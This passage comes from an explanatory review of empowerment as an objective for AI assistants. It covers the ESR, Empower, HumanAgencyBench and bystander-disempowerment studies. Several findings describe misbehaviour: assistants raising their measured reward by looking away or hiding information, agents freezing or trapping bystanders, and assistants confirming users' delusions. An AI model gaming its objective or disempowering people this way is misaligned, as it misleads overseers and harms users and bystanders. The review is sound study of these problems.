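This doesn't affect the algorithm, which estimates the average. But the picture doesn't show the signpost problem. An assistant can raise effective empowerment either by adding new corners to the shape or by getting the person to use the existing corners more evenly.

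### Does influence bring reward?

According to Myers and colleagues, their main theorem is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. Let J be the person's average total reward across all the reward functions they might have. Then, for γ close enough to 1,

E^(1/2) ≤ (β/e) · J

where β is how reliably the person chooses well and e is about 2.718. Rearranged, this says that J is at least (e/β) · √E, so high effective empowerment guarantees some reward.

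First, the proof assumes that the distant future no longer depends directly on what the person does now. Their present action can then help predict that future only by revealing what they want, since they will go on pursuing it. The mutual information between the action and the future therefore can't exceed that between the action and the person's reward function. Second, the proof uses the person's noisy rationality. Someone whose actions all earn the same reward acts at random and reveals nothing, so if a person's actions reveal a lot, they must affect that person's reward.

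The second step assumes that the person knows what their actions lead to, including how the assistant will respond. This assumption fails for someone who doesn't know that a lift switch is reversed, because their presses show where they want to go but don't take them there.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, so that no state is more likely to be valuable than any other. This is a prior over goals, although the method is meant to avoid assumptions about goals. Suppose the state records whether dinner is ready and the positions of twenty switches that nobody cares about. Under the uniform prior, each switch is as likely to matter as dinner. The designer therefore makes a judgement about what people want when choosing what the state records. Myers and colleagues say that their argument works for some other priors too, but that in general it would need a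 correction favouring the states that people want more often. Making that correction requires some knowledge of people's goals.

An example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows that irrelevant switches can give a useless interface a much higher capacity than a useful one. The useful interface lets the person reach any of four goals within three steps. The useless one blocks all four goals and gives the person seven switches that do nothing helpful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so the capacity over three steps is 3 · log2 8 = 9 bits. The useful interface has a capacity of only log2 13, or 3.70 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none.

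Effective empowerment can avoid this mistake. A person who ignores the switches generates no information with the useless interface, and 2 bits with the useful one if all four goals are equally likely. But a person who can't reach their goal might flip switches at random to pass the time. If they choose evenly among the eight options at each step, they generate all 9 bits, more than four times the 2 bits generated with the useful interface.

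The last assumption, ergodicity, is that some combination of policies gives every state a positive probability of occurring later. The proof uses it to conclude that the distant future doesn't depend on the present action. The assumption rules out irreversible outcomes, such as the player dying in the dungeon game or the spacecraft landing. A simulation can meet it by repeatedly restarting from randomly chosen states. In the real world, the assistant's worst mistakes would be irreversible, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

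Even where all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak. The theorem scales rewards so that the total stays between 0 and 1 however long the horizon is. At γ = 0.99, a single step in the right place is then worth at most 0.01. If a person with β = 5 chose between two places at each step, they would favour the better one by odds of at most e^0.05, or about 1.05 to 1. Their choices would be almost random, so their effective empowerment would be close to zero. With β = 500 they would choose decisively, but the guarantee is divided by β, so an effective empowerment of 1 would guarantee a reward of only about 0.005.

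Ji and colleagues prove a different bound that doesn't depend on β. An agent first learns a set of behaviours, then finds out its reward function and picks the best behaviour for it. If the environment has finitely many states and the prior over rewards treats all the states alike, the agent's average reward is at least about half of its effective empowerment, in the units they use. They also show that the bound can fail without these conditions. With an uneven prior, effective empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero. In continuous environments, the agent may be able to reach many places that are easy to tell apart but so close together that any smoothly varying reward is nearly the same in all of them.

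Both results are lower bounds, so they don't show that the situation with more empowerment is better. Ji and colleagues compare two states. An agent can reliably reach either of two places from the first, and any of three places, less reliably, from the second. The first state offers more empowerment, but the second gives the agent a higher average reward when it doesn't know which reward it will face. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much ESR helps people.

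### More blocks and a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the block-moving grid, using versions with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. They compared it with Du and colleagues' method, a method that infers goals, one that infers a reward function from behaviour, and an assistant that acted at random. They averaged the results over 20 training runs.

With two blocks, ESR and Du and colleagues' method reached about the same reward, although ESR learned more slowly. In the three harder versions, ESR earned significantly more, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than acting at random. The two inference methods also failed in all but the easiest version.

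This is good evidence that ESR works better than the earlier proxy in crowded grids. It is weaker evidence about inference in general, because the goal-inference assistant came from Du and colleagues' study and probably had the same trouble with a waiting person.

The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A simulated person collects ingredients and cooks them, while the assistant moves ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The simulated person was a program trained by imitation, and the assistant saw the kitchen as an image. In the Cramped Room layout, the two have to pass things through a narrow corridor. In the Coordination Ring, they pass them around a ring-shaped kitchen. The average scores were:

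| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout, 21% to 40% above the random assistant. The other two methods were weak baselines. Reward inference scored about the same as the random assistant in two layouts and far below it in the Cramped Room. Du and colleagues' method presumably got in the person's way for most of the game in that room. The comparison also lacks an assistant trained directly on the game's score, which would have shown how much room for improvement remained.

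In the Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. ESR rewards this because, as Myers and colleagues explain, it increases the effect of the person's action. The assistant was right to follow if the person had a reason for choosing the empty pot, but if they only wanted a meal soon, filling the nearly full pot would probably have been more helpful.

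### What the assistant has to see

ESR needs to observe the person's actions, though it doesn't need a list of goals or a model of how the person chooses. Observing actions is easy in a game, where each action is a command, but harder for a robot watching someone cook. Myers and colleagues list this requirement as one of the method's main limitations.

The method also assumes that the person and the assistant see the same state. If the assistant sees less, it can mistake the person's predictions for influence. Suppose the passenger in the drifting boat can see which beach the current is heading for and waves at it. If the assistant's state doesn't include the current, the wave raises its estimate of the probability of landing there from one in eight to certainty. ESR would assign the passenger 3 bits of influence, although the boat would have gone there anyway.

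Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the reward by seeing less. For example, suppose a person fetches a plate only when the soup is ready, which is half the time, and then serves it. If the assistant can see the pot, it already knows what the person will do, so their action adds no information. If it looks away, the assistant learns from the person's action whether there will be soup on the table, which is worth 1 bit. Looking away therefore raises the assistant's reward without giving the person any more control.

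ESR also learns on-policy, meaning the assistant has to learn by trial and error with the person, using its current policy. Training took about 250,000 steps on the grid with two blocks and about 1.5 million on the grid with ten. At one step per second, 1.5 million steps would take more than 17 days without a break, and a real person would have to put up with a assistant that was still learning the whole time. Myers and colleagues hope to reduce the interaction needed with methods that can learn from older data.

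All the people in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show whether a real person would find the assistant helpful or feel more in control. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. They also mention that some goals, such as having children, may reduce a person's options, and that changing a sign in the objective would produce an assistant that takes influence away from the person.

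Yang and colleagues later used effective empowerment to measure bystanders' loss of influence. They say, for example, that an agent in a locked room has more effective empowerment if it has a key, even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of capacity, but under the definition used for ESR, a key that the agent never uses does not increase effective empowerment.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which all five ESR researchers worked on, applies empowerment to assistants built on large language models and treats it as a proxy for the person's reward. It cites earlier work that found effective empowerment highly correlated with language-model agents' task performance, but that work did not train agents to increase empowerment. The correlation could weaken once an assistant is rewarded for raising measured empowerment, because the assistant could also raise the measure by covering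 signposts or looking away from the pot.

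## A coding assistant that stops where the programmer must decide

ESR's assistant has to learn by trial and error with the person it is helping, and few working programmers would put up with that. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids the problem by training a coding assistant only on existing programs. The assistant is a large language model (LLM), which continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As the programmer types, the assistant proposes the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or ignores it.

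Coding assistants tend to start well but write too much. The programmer accepts a large block of code, finds a wrong assumption in it, and has to fix the code. Training the assistant to imitate experts doesn't help much, because its code already looks realistic but solves a different problem from the one the programmer has in mind. Asking programmers what they intend would help, but it interrupts them. The researchers' method, Empower, teaches the assistant to write the obvious part and then stop.

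### Where to stop

To make a training example, the researchers take a finished program and cut it at a random point. An LLM then estimates how likely each token after the cut was, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the cumulative likelihood of the stretch so far, which falls as the stretch gets longer. The rule keeps the longest stretch for which

−log2 P(stretch | code so far) < η

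This is the same as requiring a cumulative likelihood above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η. Suppose the code so far ends in `for i in range`, and the program continues with a bracket, `len`, another bracket and the name of a list:

| Next token | Probability | Cumulative likelihood | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| len | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| ( | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
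| name of the list | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.58 |

At η = 0.32, the likelihood has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the name of the list to the programmer.

The researchers apply the rule only when preparing the training data. The assistant learns from these examples where to stop, so it doesn't check a threshold in use. The LLM that estimates the likelihoods is the assistant's own model before this training, and the researchers don't show it the problem the program is meant to solve. If they did, it could predict much more of the solution, and the assistant would learn to write those parts too. Nobody has to rate suggestions, because the researchers assume that programmers would have accepted the text that they themselves went on to write.

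### From influence to predictability

The link to empowerment starts from effective empowerment, the information a person's actions carry when they act as they usually do. Here the action is the next token the programmer writes, and the outcome is the later text:

I(token; later text | code so far) = H(token | code so far) − H(token | later text, code so far)

The last term can't be negative, so the token's influence is at most H(token | code so far), the uncertainty about the token before the programmer writes it. Calculating this entropy exactly would require the programmer's probabilities for every possible token. The researchers use the LLM's probabilities instead, and estimate the entropy from a single sample, the token the programmer wrote. The estimate is −log2 of that token's probability, and summing it over a stretch of tokens gives the left side of the rule.

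A single sample gives a rough estimate of entropy. If the programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is always either 0.15 or 3.32 bits. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is rough and say that it works well in practice for choosing completions.

Entropy is an upper bound on the programmer's influence through a piece of text. This is enough to justify letting the assistant write low-entropy text, because the programmer could have had little influence through it and so loses little. In the example, the three suggested tokens have 0.26 bits of entropy in total, while the name of the list alone has 1.32 bits.

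The bound doesn't show that unpredictable text is important. In the researchers' formal model, a program can only grow. If the later text means the whole program, it therefore always reveals which token the programmer wrote, so influence equals unpredictability, as it does for immediate choice. A fifty-fifty choice between naming a variable `total` or `result` then counts as much as a fifty-fifty choice between two algorithms, and hesitation again raises the score.

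### Does Empower maximise empowerment?

Empower applies the idea of empowerment only loosely. It limits the estimated chance that a suggestion differs from what the programmer would have written, without calculating how much influence the programmer has after the suggestion or using that influence to compare stopping points. The limit often falls at a decision, but it can also fall in routine code. If every token in a routine stretch has a probability of 0.97, the cumulative likelihood drops below 0.80 at the eighth token, so the suggestion ends after seven even though there is nothing to decide.

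Empower is more accurately described as a confidence-based stopping rule motivated by empowerment. A designer who had never heard of empowerment could have reached the same rule by reasoning that an assistant shouldn't guess when it is unsure. The 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* comes close to this description in its plain-language summary, which describes training the assistant on text that it is confident every human would write.

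Empowerment gives the assistant a reason to hand control back at that point instead of offering the most likely guess. The programmer's next token then determines something the earlier code left open. The tokens they write also carry more information on average, because the assistant has written the predictable ones. But the finished program may be the same one they would have written alone, so they don't necessarily have more influence over the result.

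The method still relies on guessing what the programmer wants. Predicting someone's next line partly requires predicting their intentions, and the assistant's instructions include "try to infer what the human wants". The method differs from ordinary goal inference in that the training discourages the assistant from acting on the doubtful part of its guess. This works only if the LLM's confidence is reliable, and language models are sometimes confidently wrong about what a user wants.

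A method closer to the definition would estimate the mutual information itself. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this for the influence of language-model agents, not of the people they work for. Its estimator, EELMA, uses nearly the same matching task as ESR but first turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Otherwise "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two different states. Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the values directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values.

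They also found that effective empowerment correlated with task performance in web browsing and tool use, and they propose using it to evaluate agents without writing tasks for them. In principle, a similar estimator could measure a programmer's influence and treat `total` and `result` as the same outcome. The training would need to increase the programmer's influence, since an assistant that learned to increase its own would be seeking power for itself.

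### Simulated programmers

The researchers trained the assistants on solutions to 4,138 questions from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The method is meant for human-written text, but another LLM, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote these solutions, and the researchers did not remove the incorrect ones. Gemma also played the programmer in the main test, so the assistants were helping the same model whose solutions they had been trained on. In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions and played the programmer.

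The test used 554 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each of up to 50 turns, the assistant suggested some code, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it, and the programmer then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The researchers compared Empower at η = 0.32 with two kinds of baseline. Some baselines were trained the same way, but on stretches of exactly 10 tokens (SFT-10), exactly 20 tokens (SFT-20) or random length. The others were models without this training, some with a cap on the length of their suggestions.

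These are the shares of problems for which the finished program passed every test:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | SFT-20 | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
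| Llama-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six combinations, although its smallest lead, 21.8% against 19.8%, could easily be due to chance. The comparison with SFT-10 and SFT-20 is the most informative because those assistants learned from the same programs and differed from Empower only in where they stopped. This comparison is good evidence that stopping by confidence works better than stopping at a fixed length.

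The size of the gain is less clear. The October 2025 version of the paper reports that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline. In its tables, the average gain over SFT-20 is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only one of the six combinations, at 191%, comes near the published average. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer includes the 192% figure. Based on the tables, Empower roughly doubled the success rate of the comparable baseline, which is still a large effect.

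The researchers also scored each assistant by how much work it saved. An incorrect program scored zero, and a correct one scored 0.999^(0.1r + 0.5w), where r is the number of tokens the programmer read and w is the number they wrote. With 300 tokens read and 100 written, a correct program would score 0.999^80, or about 0.92. Empower came first on this measure too, though it did not always have the highest acceptance rate. When Llama played the programmer, it accepted a larger share of the suggestions from untrained models capped at 10 tokens, but solved fewer problems with them.

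The simulation has no condition in which the programmer works alone, so it can't show that any of the assistants helped. This matters because the simulated programmer, unlike a real one, couldn't change code once it was in the program. Any bad suggestion it accepted was permanent, which gave a cautious assistant an advantage, so some of Empower's lead may come from doing less damage.

### Eighteen real programmers

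In the study with real people, 18 participants each worked on one of two small Python problems, simulating either a player walking across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without an assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. The assistants were Empower and Base-20, which is the same Llama-3.1-8B model without Empower's training and with a cap of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

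Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven participants (61%) found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The clearest result was that 17 of the 18 said they had to delete Empower's work less often.

The editor's logs point the same way:

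| | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in acceptance has a p-value of 0.0002, which is about what we would get by treating the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But they came from only 18 people, whose habits probably differed, so the real uncertainty is larger.

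Empower had a higher acceptance rate than Base-20 but seems to have written less of the code. Each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from Base-20. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, each participant kept about 570 characters from Empower and 1,430 from Base-20 after deletions. The true gap may be smaller, because people probably accept short suggestions more readily. Still, participants seem to have preferred the assistant that did less, which fits the idea behind the method. But the paper doesn't report how many of them solved the problem with either assistant, so its results can't show that they achieved more with Empower.

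The assistant they preferred was much less cautious than the one in the simulation. After a pilot study, the researchers set η to 4, which lowers the required likelihood from 0.80 to 0.0625, or one in sixteen. A suggestion can then contain three fifty-fifty guesses, whereas at η = 0.32 it can't contain any. In the earlier example, it would run past the name of the list. The researchers attribute the preference to the assistant continuing only while it is confident, but a one-in-sixteen chance of being right is too low to count as confidence.

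Other explanations are possible. Empower had trained on solutions to programming problems while Base-20 had not, and Empower's suggestions were about half as long. A comparison with SFT-10 would have separated the effect of the stopping rule from the effects of training and length. Participants had spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they used the assistants, so they may have known roughly what they wanted to write. This would favour an assistant that finishes lines over one that proposes solutions. The researchers note that they tested only competition-style problems, which differ from ordinary software.

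### Skills the measure doesn't count

Empower completes predictable code on the assumption that the programmer doesn't need to write it. This is probably right for an experienced programmer. But a student may need to write the same loop thirty times before it becomes obvious to them, and Empower takes away this practice because the LLM can already predict the loop. The measure doesn't capture this loss, because the student's influence over the program stays the same.

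Losing a skill doesn't always matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers a person only when that skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, judging what matters to them, or acting on that judgement. Being able to tell whether a program is correct may be such a skill, and people acquire it partly by writing routine code.

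Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test whether assistants support learning, along with five other behaviours that they connect to human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment, and they note that learning can increase empowerment in the information-theoretic sense. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users and rated their quality, and the researchers selected 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, then scored the replies of 25 LLMs by deducting points from a maximum of 10. The average scores, as percentages, were:

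| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | ask for crucial information missing from a request | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | respect an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even at the cost of money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | point out a false claim without a request to check it | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | leave a major life decision to a user who wants the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
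| Encourage Learning | guide a student towards an answer without stating it | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | decline to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

In one learning test, a student wants help working out why a statistic falls as they add variables to a model, and asks the assistant not to explain it directly. Assistants typically explained it in detail and then stated the answer anyway. On important decisions, they typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

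Empower's rule would handle some of these cases badly. When an assistant stops in an editor, the programmer can keep typing, but a user who has left something crucial out of a conversation needs to be asked about it, and Empower is designed to avoid asking questions. The measure also doesn't reward correcting false beliefs, because a person's influence over text doesn't depend on whether their beliefs are true.

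Models can do well on some parts of agency in this sense and badly on others, and newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the lowest average of any developer on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025.

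People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, o3 agreed with the average human rating at 0.58, while individual raters agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. o3's higher agreement supports using it as a judge, but the low agreement among raters means the scores depend on a contested idea of agency. Each test is a single exchange with an imaginary user, so the scores describe how assistants behave, not what happens to the people who use them. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to optimise for the scores.

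### When users hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations instead. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. This is very different from lacking empowerment in the information-theoretic sense. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered despite having few options, while someone who acts on a delusion is, even if they have many.

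Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer service, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest, from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

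Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Users had visibly acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and visibly taken actions that didn't match their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

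The potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Code completion is therefore one of the easiest places to build an assistant that leaves people in charge, and Empower's results there are weak evidence of how the same rule would work for personal advice.

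In one group of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 times or more for romantic messages, which they appeared to send with little or no change. Some users who had sent messages written by the assistant later said things like "it wasn't me". They could have written anything they liked at every turn, so they kept their available influence over the text, but they had given up deciding what to say.

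Influence over a conversation can increase as the user's grasp of reality gets worse. In another group, the assistant confirmed users' suspicions that others were watching or persecuting them, and treated everyday events as proof. If a user is equally likely to voice any of four suspicions, an assistant that confirms each with a different story gives the user 2 bits of influence, because their words determine which of four conversations follows. An assistant that answers all four with the same advice to talk to someone they trust gives them 0 bits. Measured by influence over the text, the first assistant is more empowering. A measure based on the user's life over the next few months might rank the second higher, but it would require far more than a transcript.

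Asking users which assistant they prefer doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In feedback that users submitted to Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower received a thumbs-up more often than average. They suggest this could reflect a weakness in short-term ratings or a lasting human desire to defer to others. Either way, the 78% preference for Empower is better evidence of which assistant programmers enjoyed using than of whether it left them with more control.

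## When helping one person takes control from another

Each of the assistants so far served one person, and the experiments mostly measured the effects on that person. But an assistant usually works around other people who have their own things to do. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant, which could keep the manager's calendar flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times. This would make it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. They call such a loss of control bystander disempowerment, where a bystander is someone who shares the environment but isn't the person the assistant is meant to help.

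### Measuring the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues measure the loss in effective empowerment, the influence people have when they act as they usually do. For a bystander B and an assistant with policy π_A, they add it up over time:

J_B(π_A) = expected value of Σ γ^t · E_B(S_t; π_A)

E_B(S_t; π_A) is the bystander's effective empowerment in the state at step t, and γ makes later steps count for slightly less. They then compare the assistant with a reference assistant, which works in the same environment with the same two people:

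D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

The assistant disempowers the bystander relative to the reference if D_B is positive. With γ = 0.99, a bystander who has half a bit less empowerment at each of 50 steps loses about 20 bits in total.

The assistant's own objective contains only the user's empowerment, so it has no reason to avoid gains that come at the bystander's expense. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when such trades add up to a net loss. They define a local tradeoff action as one that raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U, compared with the reference assistant, and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Both numbers are positive. The next step is to count how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference does:

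η = Σ_s d(s) · [π_A(H | s) − π_ref(H | s)]₊

Here H is the set of tradeoff actions available in state s, d(s) is the discounted number of visits to that state, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. According to the theorem,

if η · δ_B > ε, then D_B > 0

So five extra tradeoff actions that each cost the bystander at least 2 bits would outweigh any gains below 10 bits.

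The theorem amounts to little more than the claim that the bystander loses overall if the losses are larger than the gains. It also has a gap, because each loss is a long-run value and the long-run values of successive steps overlap, so adding them can count the same loss several times. Suppose an assistant releases a trapped bystander into a small room, where they have 1 bit of empowerment at each of ten steps. The reference assistant would have left them trapped with none, but it would have given them 3 bits per step if it had started with them in the room. If the user benefits too, every step in the room counts as a tradeoff in which the bystander loses at least 2 bits. The losses add up to at least 20 bits and the gain from the release is 10, so the theorem's condition holds, yet the bystander is 10 bits better off than with the reference assistant.

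The theorem is therefore best read as describing how the harm can arise. It also doesn't show how often assistants make such trades, which Yang and colleagues investigated with simulations.

### A box in the hallway

Their test environment, Disempower-Grid, is a small grid with walls and boxes that contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people head for goal cells and can't walk through boxes. Whoever reaches their goal scores a point and usually gets a new goal elsewhere. In some versions the assistant has a body, so it takes up a cell and has to stand next to a box to move it. In others it has no body and can move any box on the grid. Some versions also let it freeze the bystander for four steps.

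*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of the study, used hand-built layouts. In one of them, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander is in a hallway. The assistant pushes a box aside, which frees the user but shuts the bystander in. Stepping out of the way would have given the user the same empowerment, so the objective provided no reason to prefer that harmless move, or to pull the box back afterwards.

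Restricting the assistant didn't stop it from disempowering the bystander. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and reduced the bystander's empowerment about as much as before. An assistant without a body couldn't block anyone, but it still disempowered the bystander by moving boxes. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so more and more often during training, although its only reward was the user's empowerment. The bystander also lost control under all four of the objectives in the first version, which included measures of choice as well as empowerment.

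These examples show that the harm is possible, but not how common it is, because the layouts were built by hand. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time.

### Knowing the goal doesn't protect the bystander

In the revised version of July 2026, Yang and colleagues generated the layouts by computer. They used 5 × 5 grids, a horizon of three steps and 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. The reference assistant acted at random. They also added an assistant that pursues the user's goal, and the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control ranged from 27% to 96%, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trained for:

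| What the assistant can do | Goal inference | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Move boxes with a body | 61% | 56% |
| Freeze the bystander | 96% | 27% |

With 100 layouts, the difference between 61% and 56% could easily be chance, but the difference between 96% and 27% could not. The paper's new title, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, suits these results better than the old one because the problem is not specific to empowerment.

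The bystander's loss of control also doesn't seem to come from wrong guesses about the user. Yang and colleagues write in an appendix that an assistant trained to get the user to a goal can observe that goal. If this applies to the assistant in the table, it disempowered the bystander in nearly every layout even though it could observe the user's exact goal. Better inference would not have helped, because the objective left out the bystander's interests.

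Yang and colleagues attribute the gap in the freezing condition to how the assistant calculates the user's empowerment. The calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so freezing them adds little to the user's calculated empowerment. A bystander with a goal may get in the user's way more, for instance by repeatedly using a passage the user also needs. An assistant rewarded for the user's real trips can learn that freezing this bystander helps the user reach more goals.

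The empowerment assistant freezes the bystander less often partly by accident, because its calculation is crude. With a more realistic model of the bystander, it might do so more often. The hand-built example had already shown that an assistant can learn to freeze a bystander when trained only to increase the user's empowerment.

Encouragingly, the table shows that a more capable assistant isn't necessarily worse for bystanders, since the empowerment assistant had its lowest rate in the condition where it could freeze them. The assistant's training objective matters at least as much as its capabilities.

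### What the rates count

The rates were calculated over layouts that favour this kind of harm. The program that generated the layouts looked for a starting cell where boxes could trap the user, put boxes around it, and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path. The assistant could therefore help the user a lot at the start, but it could also take away the bystander's clear route. Such conflicts may be more or less common in real homes and offices.

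The measured loss also depends on the reference, a random assistant. That assistant probably takes longer to free the user, and until then the bystander has more of the grid to themselves. Once the user is free, two people have to share 25 cells, some of which contain walls or boxes. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from sharing the grid, which even the most considerate help would involve. The comparison could also hide harm. A random assistant moves boxes for no reason and may block the bystander itself, so another assistant could do real harm and still look no worse. An assistant that does nothing would have been a useful second comparison.

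The experiments also measure a somewhat different quantity from D_B. The definition uses the influence of a person's whole sequence of actions, given how everyone really behaves. The program measures the influence of only the first action and has everyone move at random for the rest of the horizon. For someone stepping left or right at random in a long corridor, a three-step sequence carries 1.81 bits about where they end up, while the first step alone carries 0.31 bits.

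More importantly, the program assumes that the assistant, like the others, moves at random. Suppose an assistant steps in front of the bystander whichever way they turn. The bystander's actions make almost no difference, so by the definition their empowerment is close to zero. But because the program assumes the assistant will move at random, it would give the bystander nearly the same score as someone on an open floor. It can detect a badly placed box or a freeze, but not an assistant that responds to the bystander's actions by cancelling their effects. Yet Yang and colleagues criticise measures of reachable states for missing this kind of harm.

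### Adding the two people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to make the assistant care about both people. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment:

J_U(π_A) + J_B(π_A)

They tested it on 110 variations of a single floor plan that differed only in the positions of the goal and of a key that people needed to enter it. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box. The results for the summed objective come from those 106 layouts.

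The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. (An appendix to the first version lists 51 layouts with a gain and 55 without, which would reverse the two percentages.) Where it rose, it ended up on average only about 2% higher than with a random assistant. So the sum mostly prevented harm to the bystander and did little to help them.

With the summed objective, the user reached significantly fewer goals across the 106 layouts than with an assistant devoted to them alone, while the bystander reached significantly more (p < 0.001 for both). In the floor plan's original arrangement, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

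Nearly all of the variations qualified, so selecting the 106 can't have distorted the results much. A bigger limitation is that all 106 have the same hallway and one movable obstacle in the same place. The 52% was measured only on that floor plan, and the sum might work better or worse on the computer-generated layouts.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a one-page conference abstract that preceded the first version, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) announced extensions that would let an assistant "empower one person without harming another". The later results are less favourable, because they show that such an assistant leaves its user much worse off. In the first version, Yang and colleagues doubted that this makes a good assistant. By July 2026 they were more open to the idea that it might serve society better, and wrote that the answer depends on whose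 interests an assistant should serve.

The sum also allows the trades it is supposed to prevent. An action that gives the user 2 bits and takes 1 from the bystander raises the sum, so the assistant should take it. A stricter rule would maximise the user's empowerment only among policies for which D_B is zero or less. In the hallway, the user might lose nothing under this rule, because stepping aside freed them just as well as pushing the box. But if every way of helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment even slightly, the rule would forbid any help.

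Either rule requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic when there are many bystanders. Adding up people's empowerment in bits also may not be a fair way to weigh many people's interests. Heitzig and Potham address this second problem with a different measure.

### Where the sum came from

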